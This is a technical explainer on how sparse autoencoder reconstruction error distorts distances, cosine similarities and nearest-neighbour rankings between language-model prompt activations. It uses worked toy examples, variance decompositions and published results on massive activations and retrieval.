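# How sparse autoencoder reconstruction error affects distances between prompts

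## Sparse autoencoders and the part of a prompt's activation they leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a language model. At each point in a text, that state is a vector of several thousand numbers that mean little individually. The SAE turns the vector into a short list of active features, many of which people can name, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention early features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. They also describe a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, which Anthropic manipulated to make a chatbot that always mentioned the bridge in its answers.

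The reconstruction error is the difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Two prompts that differ only in their errors have identical features, so the distance between their features is zero.

### From a prompt to a vector

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*). This vector is the token's activation at that layer. In the usual design, it depends only on that token and the tokens before it.

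A prompt of 50 tokens has 50 activations at each layer, so comparing it with another prompt requires choosing a single vector to represent it, called the prompt vector. The simplest choice is the last token's activation, since, as *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out, it is the only one that depends on the entire input. The main alternative is the mean of the activations over all tokens.

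Experiments do not settle whether the last token or the mean is better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports twelve comparisons of how well scores computed from activations detect a concept such as sentiment. The last token did significantly better than mean or max pooling (which takes the largest value in each coordinate) in eight of them and significantly worse in none. But *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) shows that last-token vectors get sharply worse as inputs grow longer, because an early token's influence on the final position can fade quickly through the layers. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs and varied how many of the sentences were about a given topic, from none to all. For environmental text in one Gemma model, a score from the mean activation had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of such sentences, compared with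 0.80 for a score from the last token. The mean seems to suit questions about how much of a text concerns a topic, while the last token is a reasonable default for short prompts that make a single point.

Researchers commonly treat prompts with nearby vectors as similar in meaning. They measure closeness by Euclidean distance or by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) tests this assumption on single words. It computes the cosine similarity between a model's internal vectors for every pair of words, then correlates these values with similarities derived from word-association responses.

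### Why the features overlap

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model stores each feature of a text, such as positive sentiment or being about dogs, as a direction in the space of activations. The activation is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value its feature has for the text. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this as an equation, which in slightly different letters reads

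x = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₘaₘ

where x is the activation, the a's are directions and the v's are feature values. The equation also gives a reason for treating distance as similarity. If one subtracts the activation of prompt B from that of prompt A, every feature with the same value in both prompts cancels, and only the features on which the prompts disagree are left.

A space of 4,000 dimensions could hold only 4,000 features if all their directions were at right angles. Language models appear to hold far more. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the extraction of millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose activations have orders of magnitude fewer dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to represent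 five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. It stored additional features, with overlapping directions, when each was rarely active.

When features overlap, one active feature also looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. This interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active together. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store all m features and recover each value approximately with a linear readout. With k fixed, doubling the number of dimensions roughly squares the number of features that fit.

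The features therefore do not line up with the individual numbers in an activation, and an SAE is used to find their directions. The hypothesis behind SAEs may be only partly true. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites work that found circular representations, which take up more than one dimension, in the models Mistral and Llama. Such representations fit poorly into a short sum of directions, and some of their structure may well end up in the reconstruction error.

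### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes the code z from the activation x, and the decoder computes the reconstruction r from the code:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

r = Dz + b

The activation has d entries and the code has m entries, with m much larger than d. Each entry of the code is a latent. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for what an SAE has learned and "feature" for what the language model itself represents. The matrix W computes one score per latent from x, the vector c shifts the scores, and the function σ sets nearly all of them to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, usually of length one. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its value, sums the results, and adds the fixed offset b.

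The reconstruction error is what remains:

e = x − r

Engels and colleagues call it "dark matter", and much of their work concerns how far a linear map can predict it from the activation.

During training, W, D, b and c change so as to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

L = ‖x − r‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second is a penalty for using latents, weighted by λ. In early SAEs, σ replaced negative scores with zero and S was the sum of the latent values. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this penalty pulls every latent value towards zero, even those that should be large. Two newer rules avoid this problem.

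Gao and colleagues use the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest scores and sets all others to zero. This limits the number of active latents, so the loss doesn't need its second term. The JumpReLU rule comes from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*. It learns a threshold for each latent, leaving scores above the threshold unchanged and setting scores below it to zero. With this rule, S is the number of active latents. Unlike TopK, which uses the same number of latents on every token, JumpReLU can use more on some tokens than on others.

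L0 is the average number of active latents per activation. For a TopK SAE, it equals k. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, the single-layer SAEs have between about 16,000 and one million latents, and their target L0 ranges from 10 to 150. They therefore represent an activation of several thousand numbers with roughly a few dozen active latents.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a given training method and number of latents, making the code sparser usually makes the reconstruction less accurate. Perfect reconstruction has little value in itself. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent, but those latents would be uninformative.

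The standard measure of the loss is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

FVU = E‖x − r‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where E stands for the average over many activations and x̄ is the mean activation of the training data. An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of one means that the SAE does no better than someone who ignores the input and answers with the mean every time. Reported values depend heavily on what one counts: the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on the model Qwen-2.5-7B leave 0.04% of the variance unexplained, or 33% if one first removes the single direction along which the activations vary most.

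The average in the FVU normally runs over all the tokens in a large body of text, such as the 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens that McDougall and colleagues used. Prompt vectors come only from the last token of each prompt, so their FVU can be higher or lower than the FVU over all tokens.

An SAE works on the activation of a single token, so for a prompt vector made by averaging, one can run the SAE on each token and average the results. Because averaging preserves sums, the mean activation equals the mean reconstruction plus the mean error. Token errors partly cancel in the mean if they point in different directions, but not if they all point in the same direction. With max pooling, the pooled activation generally does not equal the pooled reconstruction plus the pooled error, because the largest value of a sum can differ from the sum of the largest values.

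### A worked example

Take activations with three numbers and an SAE with four latents, whose directions are

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0, −0.6, 0.8)
- d₄ = (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

Let b and c be zero, let each row of W equal its latent's direction, and let the activation function be TopK with k = 2. Four directions in three dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and d₃ and d₄ are fairly close together.

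Suppose prompt A has the activation x = (3, 2, 1). The encoder's scores are 3, 2, −0.4 and −1. TopK keeps the first two, which gives the code z = (3, 2, 0, 0). The decoder computes 3d₁ + 2d₂, which gives the reconstruction r = (3, 2, 0). The error is e = x − r = (0, 0, 1). The reconstruction's squared length is 13, which is 93% of the activation's squared length of 14.

The error also depends on how the SAE selects latents. A JumpReLU SAE with the same directions and a threshold of 2.5 on every latent would keep only the first score. Its reconstruction would be (3, 0, 0) and its error would be (0, 2, 1), which has a squared length of 5, compared with 1 for TopK.

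Prompt B has the activation (3, 2, −1). Its scores are 3, 2, −2 and −2.6, so under TopK it gets the same code and reconstruction as prompt A. Its error is (0, 0, −1). The two activations are a distance of 2 apart, and their reconstructions lose all of that distance. If these were the only two activations in the data, the FVU would be exactly 1, even though the SAE reproduces 93% of each vector's squared length. This is because the part it reproduces is the same in both vectors and contributes nothing to the distance between them.

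### Three ways to compare two prompts

The raw distance is the distance between the two full activations. The reconstruction distance is the distance between their reconstructions, measured in the same space. The code distance is any distance computed on the codes. It can be the Euclidean or cosine distance between them, or it can ignore the values and compare only which latents are active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compare active latents using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of latents active for both of two words divided by the number active for at least one. They then compare the results with the cosine similarity of the original activations.

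For prompts A and B in the example, the reconstruction distance and the code distance are both zero. The two distances generally differ, because the code distance is calculated as if all latent directions were at right angles. Suppose one prompt activates only latent 3 and another activates only latent 4, both with a value of 1. The Euclidean distance between their codes is 1.41, but the distance between their reconstructions is only 0.85, because d₃ and d₄ point in similar directions. A code distance can therefore differ from the raw distance both because it omits the errors and because it doesn't account for the angles between latent directions. The reconstruction distance omits only the errors, so it is better for isolating their effect.

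Gao and colleagues shift each activation and rescale it to length one before it enters the SAE. With such an SAE, raw and reconstruction distances have to be on the same scale, or the effect of rescaling will look like reconstruction error.

Prompts A and B are an extreme case. Two real prompts usually differ in both their codes and their errors, and the difference between the errors may add to the difference between the reconstructions or cancel part of it. No published study seems to have measured how much of the distance between prompts comes from the errors, so any account of how leaving them out affects a comparison has to rely partly on algebra and partly on measurements that researchers made for other purposes.

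## How a distance between two prompts divides into a feature part and an error part

For two prompts, let Δx be the first prompt's activation minus the second's, and let Δr and Δe be the corresponding differences between their reconstructions and between their errors. Each activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, so

Δx = Δr + Δe

The decoder's fixed offset b appears in both reconstructions, so it cancels. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, apply this equation to pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation, such as "She is at the store" and "She is not at the store". For each language, they average the activation difference over 150 pairs. Adding this average to a model's activations while it translates usually makes the translation negative, and subtracting it usually removes a negation. They also show that the average rebuilt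 from all of an SAE's latents differs from the original by exactly the average difference between the two sentences' errors.

Averaging over 150 pairs can make the reconstruction look better than it is for individual pairs, because unrelated error differences mostly cancel in the average. The distance within any one pair still includes that pair's full error difference.

To get from differences to distances, take the squared length of both sides:

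‖Δx‖² = ‖Δr‖² + ‖Δe‖² + 2Δr·Δe

The first term on the right is the squared reconstruction distance. The second is the squared distance between the two errors, and dividing it by ‖Δx‖² gives the error share. The third is the cross term, which depends on the angle between Δr and Δe. When it is positive, the errors differ in roughly the same direction as the reconstructions, and leaving out the errors makes the prompts look closer than they are. When it is negative and larger in magnitude than the second term, the reconstructions are further apart than the activations.

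The small SAE from the earlier worked example can produce the negative case. It reconstructs prompt A, with activation (3, 2, 1), as (3, 2, 0). Let prompt C have the activation (0, 0, 2). Latents 3 and 4 both score 1.6 and the other two score zero, so TopK keeps latents 3 and 4. Their directions overlap, so their sum overshoots, and the reconstruction is (−0.96, −0.96, 2.56). For prompts A and C the identity then reads

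14 = 31.0 + 4.3 − 21.3

The activations are 3.7 apart and the reconstructions are 5.6 apart. The error share is 4.3/14, or 31%, of the squared distance, but it is not a share in the ordinary sense because the reconstruction term alone is more than twice the total. The error share measures how much of the squared distance is missing only if the cross term is small.

The reconstruction distance differs from the raw distance by at most ‖Δe‖, whatever the sign of the cross term. *No More K-means* (2026), which concerns document retrieval, gives a similar bound for inner products. If no vector is longer than B and no error is longer than ε, replacing two vectors with their reconstructions changes their inner product by at most 2Bε + ε². This bound is weak unless the errors are tiny. For vectors of length one with squared errors of 0.2, it is 1.09, while the inner product itself must lie between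 −1 and 1. Averages over many pairs are more informative than this worst-case bound.

### Unrelated prompts

Suppose one draws two prompts independently from the same collection. Let V(x) be the variance of the activations, meaning their average squared distance from their mean, and let V(e) be the variance of the errors. The average squared distance between two independent draws is twice the variance, because each draw contributes its own spread around the mean and the product of the two deviations averages to zero. Therefore

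E‖Δe‖² / E‖Δx‖² = 2V(e) / 2V(x) = V(e) / V(x)

This differs from the FVU only in the numerator, where the FVU has E‖e‖², which equals V(e) plus the squared length of the mean error. If the mean error is zero, the expected error share for unrelated prompts is the FVU. Otherwise, the FVU is higher than that share, because an error that is the same for every prompt cancels when one prompt is subtracted from another.

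Training pushes the mean error towards zero, because adding any nonzero mean error to the offset b, and adjusting c to keep the codes the same, would lower the loss. But this applies to the mean over all training tokens, and the mean error over the last tokens of prompts may still differ from zero.

A share of the squared distance can be misleading about the distance itself, because distance is a square root. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports that two activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small are on average 81.59 apart. If an SAE for that layer had an FVU of 0.10 (an invented figure), the errors would make up 10% of the squared distance for a typical pair with no cross term. The two errors would be about 26 apart, almost a third of the raw distance. The two reconstructions would be about 77 apart, so leaving out the errors would shorten the distance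 by only 5%.

### When the cross term averages to zero

Many activations can share the same code. Suppose the reconstruction r is the mean of all activations with that code. Their errors e then average to zero. Since r is the same for all of these activations, the product r·e also averages to zero within each code, and therefore over all activations. For two independent prompts, the same reasoning applies to the products of one prompt's reconstruction with the other's error, so the cross term is zero on average, though not for every pair.

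This result is older than SAEs. Jégou, Douze and Schmid (2011), in *Product Quantization for Nearest Neighbor Search*, compressed vectors that describe images by replacing each one with the mean of a group of similar vectors. They showed that, given the groups that two vectors belong to, the expected squared distance between the originals is the squared distance between the reconstructions plus the average squared error of each of the two groups. Squared distances between reconstructions are therefore too small on average.

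*Pairwise Quantization* (Babenko, Arandjelović and Lempitsky, 2016) covers the case in which only one of two vectors is compressed. The inner product is then correct on average, while the squared distance is too small by the mean squared error. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by both lengths, so it is too large if the inner product is right and the lengths are too short. If the errors hold 19% of each activation's squared length and are unrelated to each other, a raw cosine similarity of 0.50 would become about 0.62 after reconstruction.

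An SAE does not have to satisfy the best-guess condition. Its decoder can only add up fixed directions, while the mean activation for a given code may depend on the code in a more complicated way. A weaker condition is enough. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define the relative reconstruction bias

γ = E‖r‖² / E[r·x]

Dividing all reconstructions by γ makes them as accurate as any single rescaling can. If γ is 1, no single rescaling improves them, and r·e averages to zero. If the mean error is also zero, the cross term for unrelated prompts averages to zero too.

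The value of γ depends on how the SAE was trained. A gated SAE uses one part of its encoder to decide which latents are active and another to set their values, and it applies the sparsity penalty only to the first. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that γ was close to 1 for gated SAEs on a one-layer language model, while for ordinary SAEs it was below 1 and fell further as the penalty grew. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports values of about 0.98 for SAEs trained on a chess model and 0.80 for those trained on an Othello model. For activations with mean zero, a γ of 0.80 implies a cross term half as large as the reconstruction term.

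### A change of scale and a change of order

A γ below 1 indicates shrinkage, meaning that reconstructions are systematically too small. In the simplest case, every activation has the reconstruction r = 0.9x, and the activations have mean zero. The error is then 0.1x and the FVU is 0.01, or 1%. But Δr is 0.9Δx, so the squared reconstruction distance is only 81% of the squared raw distance. As fractions of ‖Δx‖², the three terms are

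1 = 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.18

The squared distance falls 19% short even though the FVU is 1%. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the cross term, because each error points in exactly the same direction as its reconstruction.

This shrinkage has little effect on comparisons. It multiplies every distance by 0.9, so whichever of two prompts was closer to a third remains closer, and cosine similarities do not change. It causes errors only with a fixed cut-off. For example, if someone treats all prompts within a distance of 10 as near-duplicates, pairs that are really 11 apart will count too unless they first divide the distances by 0.9.

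Omitting features is different from shrinking them, but it can also make reconstructions short. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, are about 10% shorter than the activations, which could have either cause. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that when γ is 1, the average squared lengths of the reconstruction and the error add up to that of the activation, so any imperfect SAE produces short reconstructions. If γ were 1 and all reconstructions were 10% shorter than their activations, the errors would hold 19% of the squared length. The table compares the two explanations, using invented SAEs, activations with mean zero and averages over unrelated pairs.

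| | Pure shrinkage (r = 0.9x) | Pure omission (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reconstruction relative to activation | 90% | 90% |
| Reconstruction term | 81% | 81% |
| Error term | 1% | 19% |
| Cross term | 18% | 0% |
| FVU | 1% | 19% |
| Order of distances | Unchanged | Can change |

The direction of the error can distinguish these cases, but the lengths of the reconstructions and the average shortfall in squared distance cannot. Under pure shrinkage, the error has a cosine similarity of 1 with the activation. Engels and colleagues fitted the best linear prediction of the Gemma Scope error and found that its cosine similarity with the activation was only about 0.5, so shrinkage explains at most part of that error.

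Uneven shrinkage can also change the order of distances. If a latent's direction exactly matches a feature with value v, the loss with the original sparsity penalty is (v − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's value. This is smallest at f = v − λ/2, so the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each active latent, whereas uniform shrinkage would subtract a fixed percentage. The difference between two prompts on this latent is therefore unchanged if both have the feature at values large enough to keep the latent active, but it shrinks by λ/2 if only one does.

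For example, if λ is 1 and three prompts have feature values of 2, 0 and 3.8 (again invented numbers), their latent values are 1.5, 0 and 3.3. Measured by feature values, the first prompt is 2 away from the second and 1.8 away from the third, so the third is closer. Measured by latent values, the first prompt is 1.5 away from the second and still 1.8 away from the third, so the second is closer.

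Correcting the values after training doesn't fully solve this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an ordinary SAE and trained only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of a gated SAE's improvement, which suggests that the penalty also makes the latent directions worse.

### Related prompts

People often compare prompts that are not independent, such as a question and its paraphrase, or two prompts that differ by one word. The activations in such a pair are close together, so the total distance is small, and the FVU no longer gives the error's share of it.

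Let x₁ and x₂ be the two activations of a related pair. Their correlation is

ρx = E[(x₁ − x̄)·(x₂ − x̄)] / V(x)

It is 0 for unrelated prompts and 1 for identical activations. Define ρe in the same way for the errors. The product of the two deviations, which averaged to zero for unrelated prompts, now has to stay in the calculation:

E‖Δx‖² = 2V(x)(1 − ρx)

E‖Δe‖² = 2V(e)(1 − ρe)

If the mean error is zero, dividing the second line by the first gives

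error share = FVU × (1 − ρe) / (1 − ρx)

The formula assumes that the prompts in the pairs, considered individually, have the same variance and FVU as the collection used to measure the FVU. Reading the result as the part missing from the squared reconstruction distance also requires assuming that the cross terms are zero.

Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.2 and two paraphrases have a ρx of 0.9 (both values are invented). If ρe is also 0.9, the error share is 20%, the same as for unrelated prompts. The share rises to 80% (0.2 × 0.4 / 0.1) if ρe is 0.6, and falls to 10% (0.2 × 0.05 / 0.1) if ρe is 0.95. At a ρe of 0.5, the share would be 100%, and the SAE would give both paraphrases the same reconstruction.

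The same SAE, with the same FVU, can therefore lose most of the distance between paraphrases or very little of it, depending on whether rewording a prompt changes the errors less, relative to their size, than it changes the full activations. The share of the distance lost would be low if the errors mostly reflect the topic, which paraphrases have in common, and high if they mostly reflect the exact wording. An average score such as the FVU does not distinguish these cases because it is computed from individual activations rather than pairs.

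The assumption about cross terms is also much less safe for related prompts. A prompt's error is unrelated to its own reconstruction, by the best-guess argument, and for independent prompts it is also unrelated to the other prompt's reconstruction. But with two versions of the same prompt, a feature may be in one version's reconstruction and the other's error.

Consider a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2.5 and two nearly identical prompts, in which the feature has values of 2.6 and 2.4. The SAE keeps the first value and sets the second to zero. Along this direction, the activations differ by 0.2 and the reconstructions differ by 2.6. The identity becomes

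0.04 = 6.76 + 5.76 − 12.48

The reconstruction distance is 13 times too large. The effect would be less extreme in a real activation with many other differences, but a small edit that moves a feature across its threshold will always change the reconstruction more than it changes the activation along that feature's direction. A minimal edit can seem too small if the SAE has no latent for what changed, or too large if a latent switches on or off.

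### How the nearest neighbour can change

The distances between a prompt and its nearest neighbors are small, so an omission that hardly affects the distances between unrelated prompts can change which neighbor is closest. To show this, the worked example keeps prompts A and B and adds prompt D, which has the activation (4, 2, 1). All coordinates are invented, and the SAE again uses TopK with k = 2.

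| Prompt | Activation | Reconstruction | Error | Raw distance from A | Reconstruction distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (3, 2, −1) | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| D | (4, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

A's nearest neighbour is D when distances are measured between full activations, but B when they are measured between reconstructions. Cosine similarity shows the same reversal. A's activation is more similar to D's (0.99) than to B's (0.86), but its reconstruction is identical to B's. Rescaling cannot fix this, because the distance between A's and B's reconstructions would still be zero.

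The order of the candidates depends on how unevenly the omission affects them. The reconstructions lose 4 units of squared distance between A and B, and none between A and D. This difference of 4 is larger than the original gap of 3 between the two squared distances, so the order flips. An equal loss of any size for both candidates would have left the order unchanged.

This also limits the benefit of adding the average missing amount back. Jégou and colleagues tried this with their image vectors, compressing only one vector of each pair. The correction changed the average bias of the estimated distances from −0.044 to 0.002, but it made the individual estimates slightly more variable and worsened nearest-neighbour search on average. They recommend the correction only to people who need the distances themselves.

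The best evidence on how SAEs affect order comes from text retrieval. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained SAEs on vectors from SimLM, a model that represents each search query and each passage by a single vector and ranks passages by similarity to the query. They then ranked the passages using the reconstructions. With 32 active latents, the SAE had a normalised error (another name for FVU) of 0.19, and the original and new rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.93 over a set of test queries.

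The top of the ranking got worse by more than this suggests. On the main set of queries, a standard score for how high the first relevant passage appears in the top ten fell by about a fifth, from 0.411 to 0.328. The share of relevant passages in the top thousand fell only from 0.986 to 0.964. With 128 active latents, the error was 0.11, the rank correlation was 0.96 and the top-ten score was 0.371.

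This is probably because most passages are far from the query and differ widely in distance, so moderate omissions seldom change their order, while the best candidates differ only slightly. But a lower rank correlation does not always mean a larger drop in the top-ten score. On NFCorpus, which the SAE had not been trained on, the rank correlation with 32 latents was 0.81, but the top-ten score fell by 11%, from 0.498 to 0.444.

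The size of these losses may not carry over to prompts, because SimLM's vectors are made to be compared with each other, while a language model's activations also have to help predict the next token. The pattern probably does carry over, since it comes from the small gaps between close candidates rather than anything specific to retrieval. Anyone who uses reconstructions to find a prompt's nearest neighbours should check the top few against the full activations, even if the overall ranking agrees well.

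## How much of the variation between prompts lies in the error

For two unrelated prompts, the error's expected share of the squared distance is roughly the FVU, provided the FVU is measured on the same kind of vectors that represent the prompts. Published FVUs are measured on tokens in running text, so they give only a first estimate of the share. The estimate is poor if a single direction holds most of the variance, or if tokens vary much more within a text than texts differ from one another.

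### How the error shrinks as SAEs grow

Engels and colleagues measured how the FVU depends on the number of latents, using Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At each width from about 16,000 to one million latents, they took the SAE whose L0 was closest to 60. Their results fit the formula

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

where N is the number of latents. The formula gives an FVU of 31% for 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for 1,048,576. Each eightfold increase in width roughly halves the part above 18.6%, which is the level that the curve approaches but never reaches. If the trend continued, an FVU of 20% would take about 16 million latents.

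Gao and colleagues had earlier found the same form, a power law plus a constant, and suspected that the constant comes from structure in the activations too dense for a small number of features to capture. Whatever its cause, the constant means that wider SAEs of this kind would still leave out almost a fifth of the variance at this layer.

Engels and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens and counted only the tokens after position 200, because SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more easily. Many prompts are shorter than 200 tokens, so their FVU may be lower than the formula suggests. On specialised prompts, a general-purpose SAE may have a higher FVU than one trained for their subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Gemma Scope with SAEs trained for a specific domain, and reports that the specialised SAEs explain about 15–20% more variance at every L0.

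Gemma Scope's short reconstructions could come from shrinkage or from omission. In the same comparison, *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports a relative reconstruction bias close to 1 for both kinds of SAE, which suggests omission, with a small cross term for unrelated prompts. With an FVU of 25% and no cross term, two errors would typically be half as far apart as the activations, and the reconstructions would be 13% closer together than the activations.

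### One direction can hold nearly all of the variance

In many language models, a few tokens have activations with one or more coordinates far larger than any in other tokens. Early layers produce these massive activations, often on the first token of a text. They attract attention from other tokens, and their values often depend little on what the text is about.

A few such tokens are enough to dominate the variance, because each token's contribution grows with the square of its distance from the mean. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which activations vary most, and in affected models it points from the ordinary tokens towards the massive ones. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. These were GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia (a family of research models), two Llama models, two Gemma 2 models, and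 Qwen-2.5-7B.

PC1 also seems to contain little of the information people usually want to compare. Delisle and Tan averaged activations over up to 64 tokens and trained classifiers to recognise a text's sentiment, topic or emotion. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the average accuracy over four datasets was 86.2% with the full activation, 86.3% without PC1 and 38.7% with PC1 alone.

They call the variance outside PC1 "content variance". The content FVU is the FVU computed after removing PC1 from both the activations and the errors. Since PC1 is at right angles to everything else, squared lengths along it and outside it simply add up. If w₁ is the fraction of the variance on PC1, then

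total FVU = w₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (content FVU)

An SAE trained to minimise squared error has a strong incentive to get PC1 right. In these experiments, it did so almost exactly: PC1 accounted for less than 0.3% of the total squared error. Dropping the first term gives

content FVU ≈ total FVU / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the content FVU is about 890 times the total FVU. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in every model measured.

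The table shows results for nine of the models on held-out Wikipedia text. Delisle and Tan trained these SAEs themselves, using the TopK rule with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as the activation has entries. The last column is for SAEs trained without PC1, described later in this section.

| Model | Variance on PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU, trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
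| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

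The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B has by far the lowest total FVU in the table but the highest content FVU. Delisle and Tan give the overall range of content FVUs as 12–33%, which starts slightly above the lowest value here because they also measured it on other text. These SAEs are not unusually weak, since keeping the 64 largest principal components after PC1 instead of using the SAEs would leave 34–74% of the content variance unexplained.

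Doubling the number of active latents reduces the content FVU more than doubling the total number of latents. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs, an SAE with 64 active latents left 14.9% of the content variance unexplained. Doubling the total number of latents lowered this to 13.1%, while doubling the number of active ones lowered it to 11.3%.

### Which tokens and layers are affected

Massive activations enter a prompt vector only if the vector includes their token positions. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 after leaving out the first token of each text. PC1's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. It stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and fell only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, so Qwen and Pythia must also have massive activations at later positions.

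The result for Llama depends on a marker that its tokenizer normally places at the start of every text. Without the marker, PC1 still held 91% of the variance after the first token was left out. The marker had the opposite effect in Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 held 77% of the variance with it and only 9% without it. Tokenizing the same prompts differently can therefore produce very different total FVUs.

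PC1's share of the variance differs just as much between layers. In Pythia-160M, it was 10% after the first layer, 93% in the middle of the network and 45% near the end. In Pythia-1.4B, it was about 93% at layer 12 and 11% at the last layer.

Total FVU also depends on the length of the test texts. Delisle and Tan tested one publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M. With 128-token texts, its total FVU was 2.4% and its content FVU was 19.4%. With 2,049-token texts, where first tokens are rarer, its total FVU was 11.9% and its content FVU was 17.8%. Total FVU rose fivefold although the SAE's performance outside PC1 hardly changed.

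### The error share between two ordinary tokens

Average squared distances are proportional to the variance, so massive tokens dominate them too. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have very large activations, so about 2.8% of random pairs contain exactly one of them. These pairs account for nearly all of the average squared distance, and the SAE reconstructs that distance very well. The total FVU is a correct average over all pairs, but one can infer almost nothing from it about the other 97%.

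When two ordinary tokens have nearly equal values on PC1, they differ almost entirely in content, so reconstructing PC1 accurately doesn't lower the error share. If the tokens are otherwise unrelated, the SAE leaves out a fraction of their content difference close to the content FVU. For such a pair from the Qwen-2.5-7B data, the expected error share is therefore about 30%, not 0.04%. This is an inference from token-level averages, and it assumes that the pair's content variance and content errors are typical.

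If the two PC1 values differ by δ, and C is the average squared distance outside PC1, the expected share becomes

error share ≈ content FVU × C / (C + δ²)

When δ² equals C, the share is half the content FVU. The share approaches the tiny headline figure only when the difference along PC1 is much larger than all other differences combined.

Delisle and Tan also evaluated their SAEs on only those tokens whose activations were less than ten times the median length. The results support the inference:

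| Model | Total FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, ordinary tokens | Content FVU, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% | 12.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 1.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4% | 17.4% | 19.8% |

The totals in the middle column probably still understate the error's share of the differences between ordinary tokens. They measure variance around the mean of all training tokens, and the massive tokens shift this mean along PC1, away from the ordinary ones. This gives all ordinary tokens roughly the same offset from the mean, which counts as variance in the FVU but cancels in the difference between two ordinary tokens.

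To estimate the size of the offset, suppose a fraction p of the tokens sits at one point on PC1 and the rest, the ordinary tokens, sit at another. The squared offset of the ordinary tokens is then p/(1 − p) times the variance along PC1. For GPT-2, this is 0.44 times the content variance. The difference between the total and content FVUs of ordinary tokens implies that their variance along PC1 is also about 0.44 times the content variance, so the offset explains essentially all of it. For Pythia-1.4B, the two numbers are 0.75 and 0.78.

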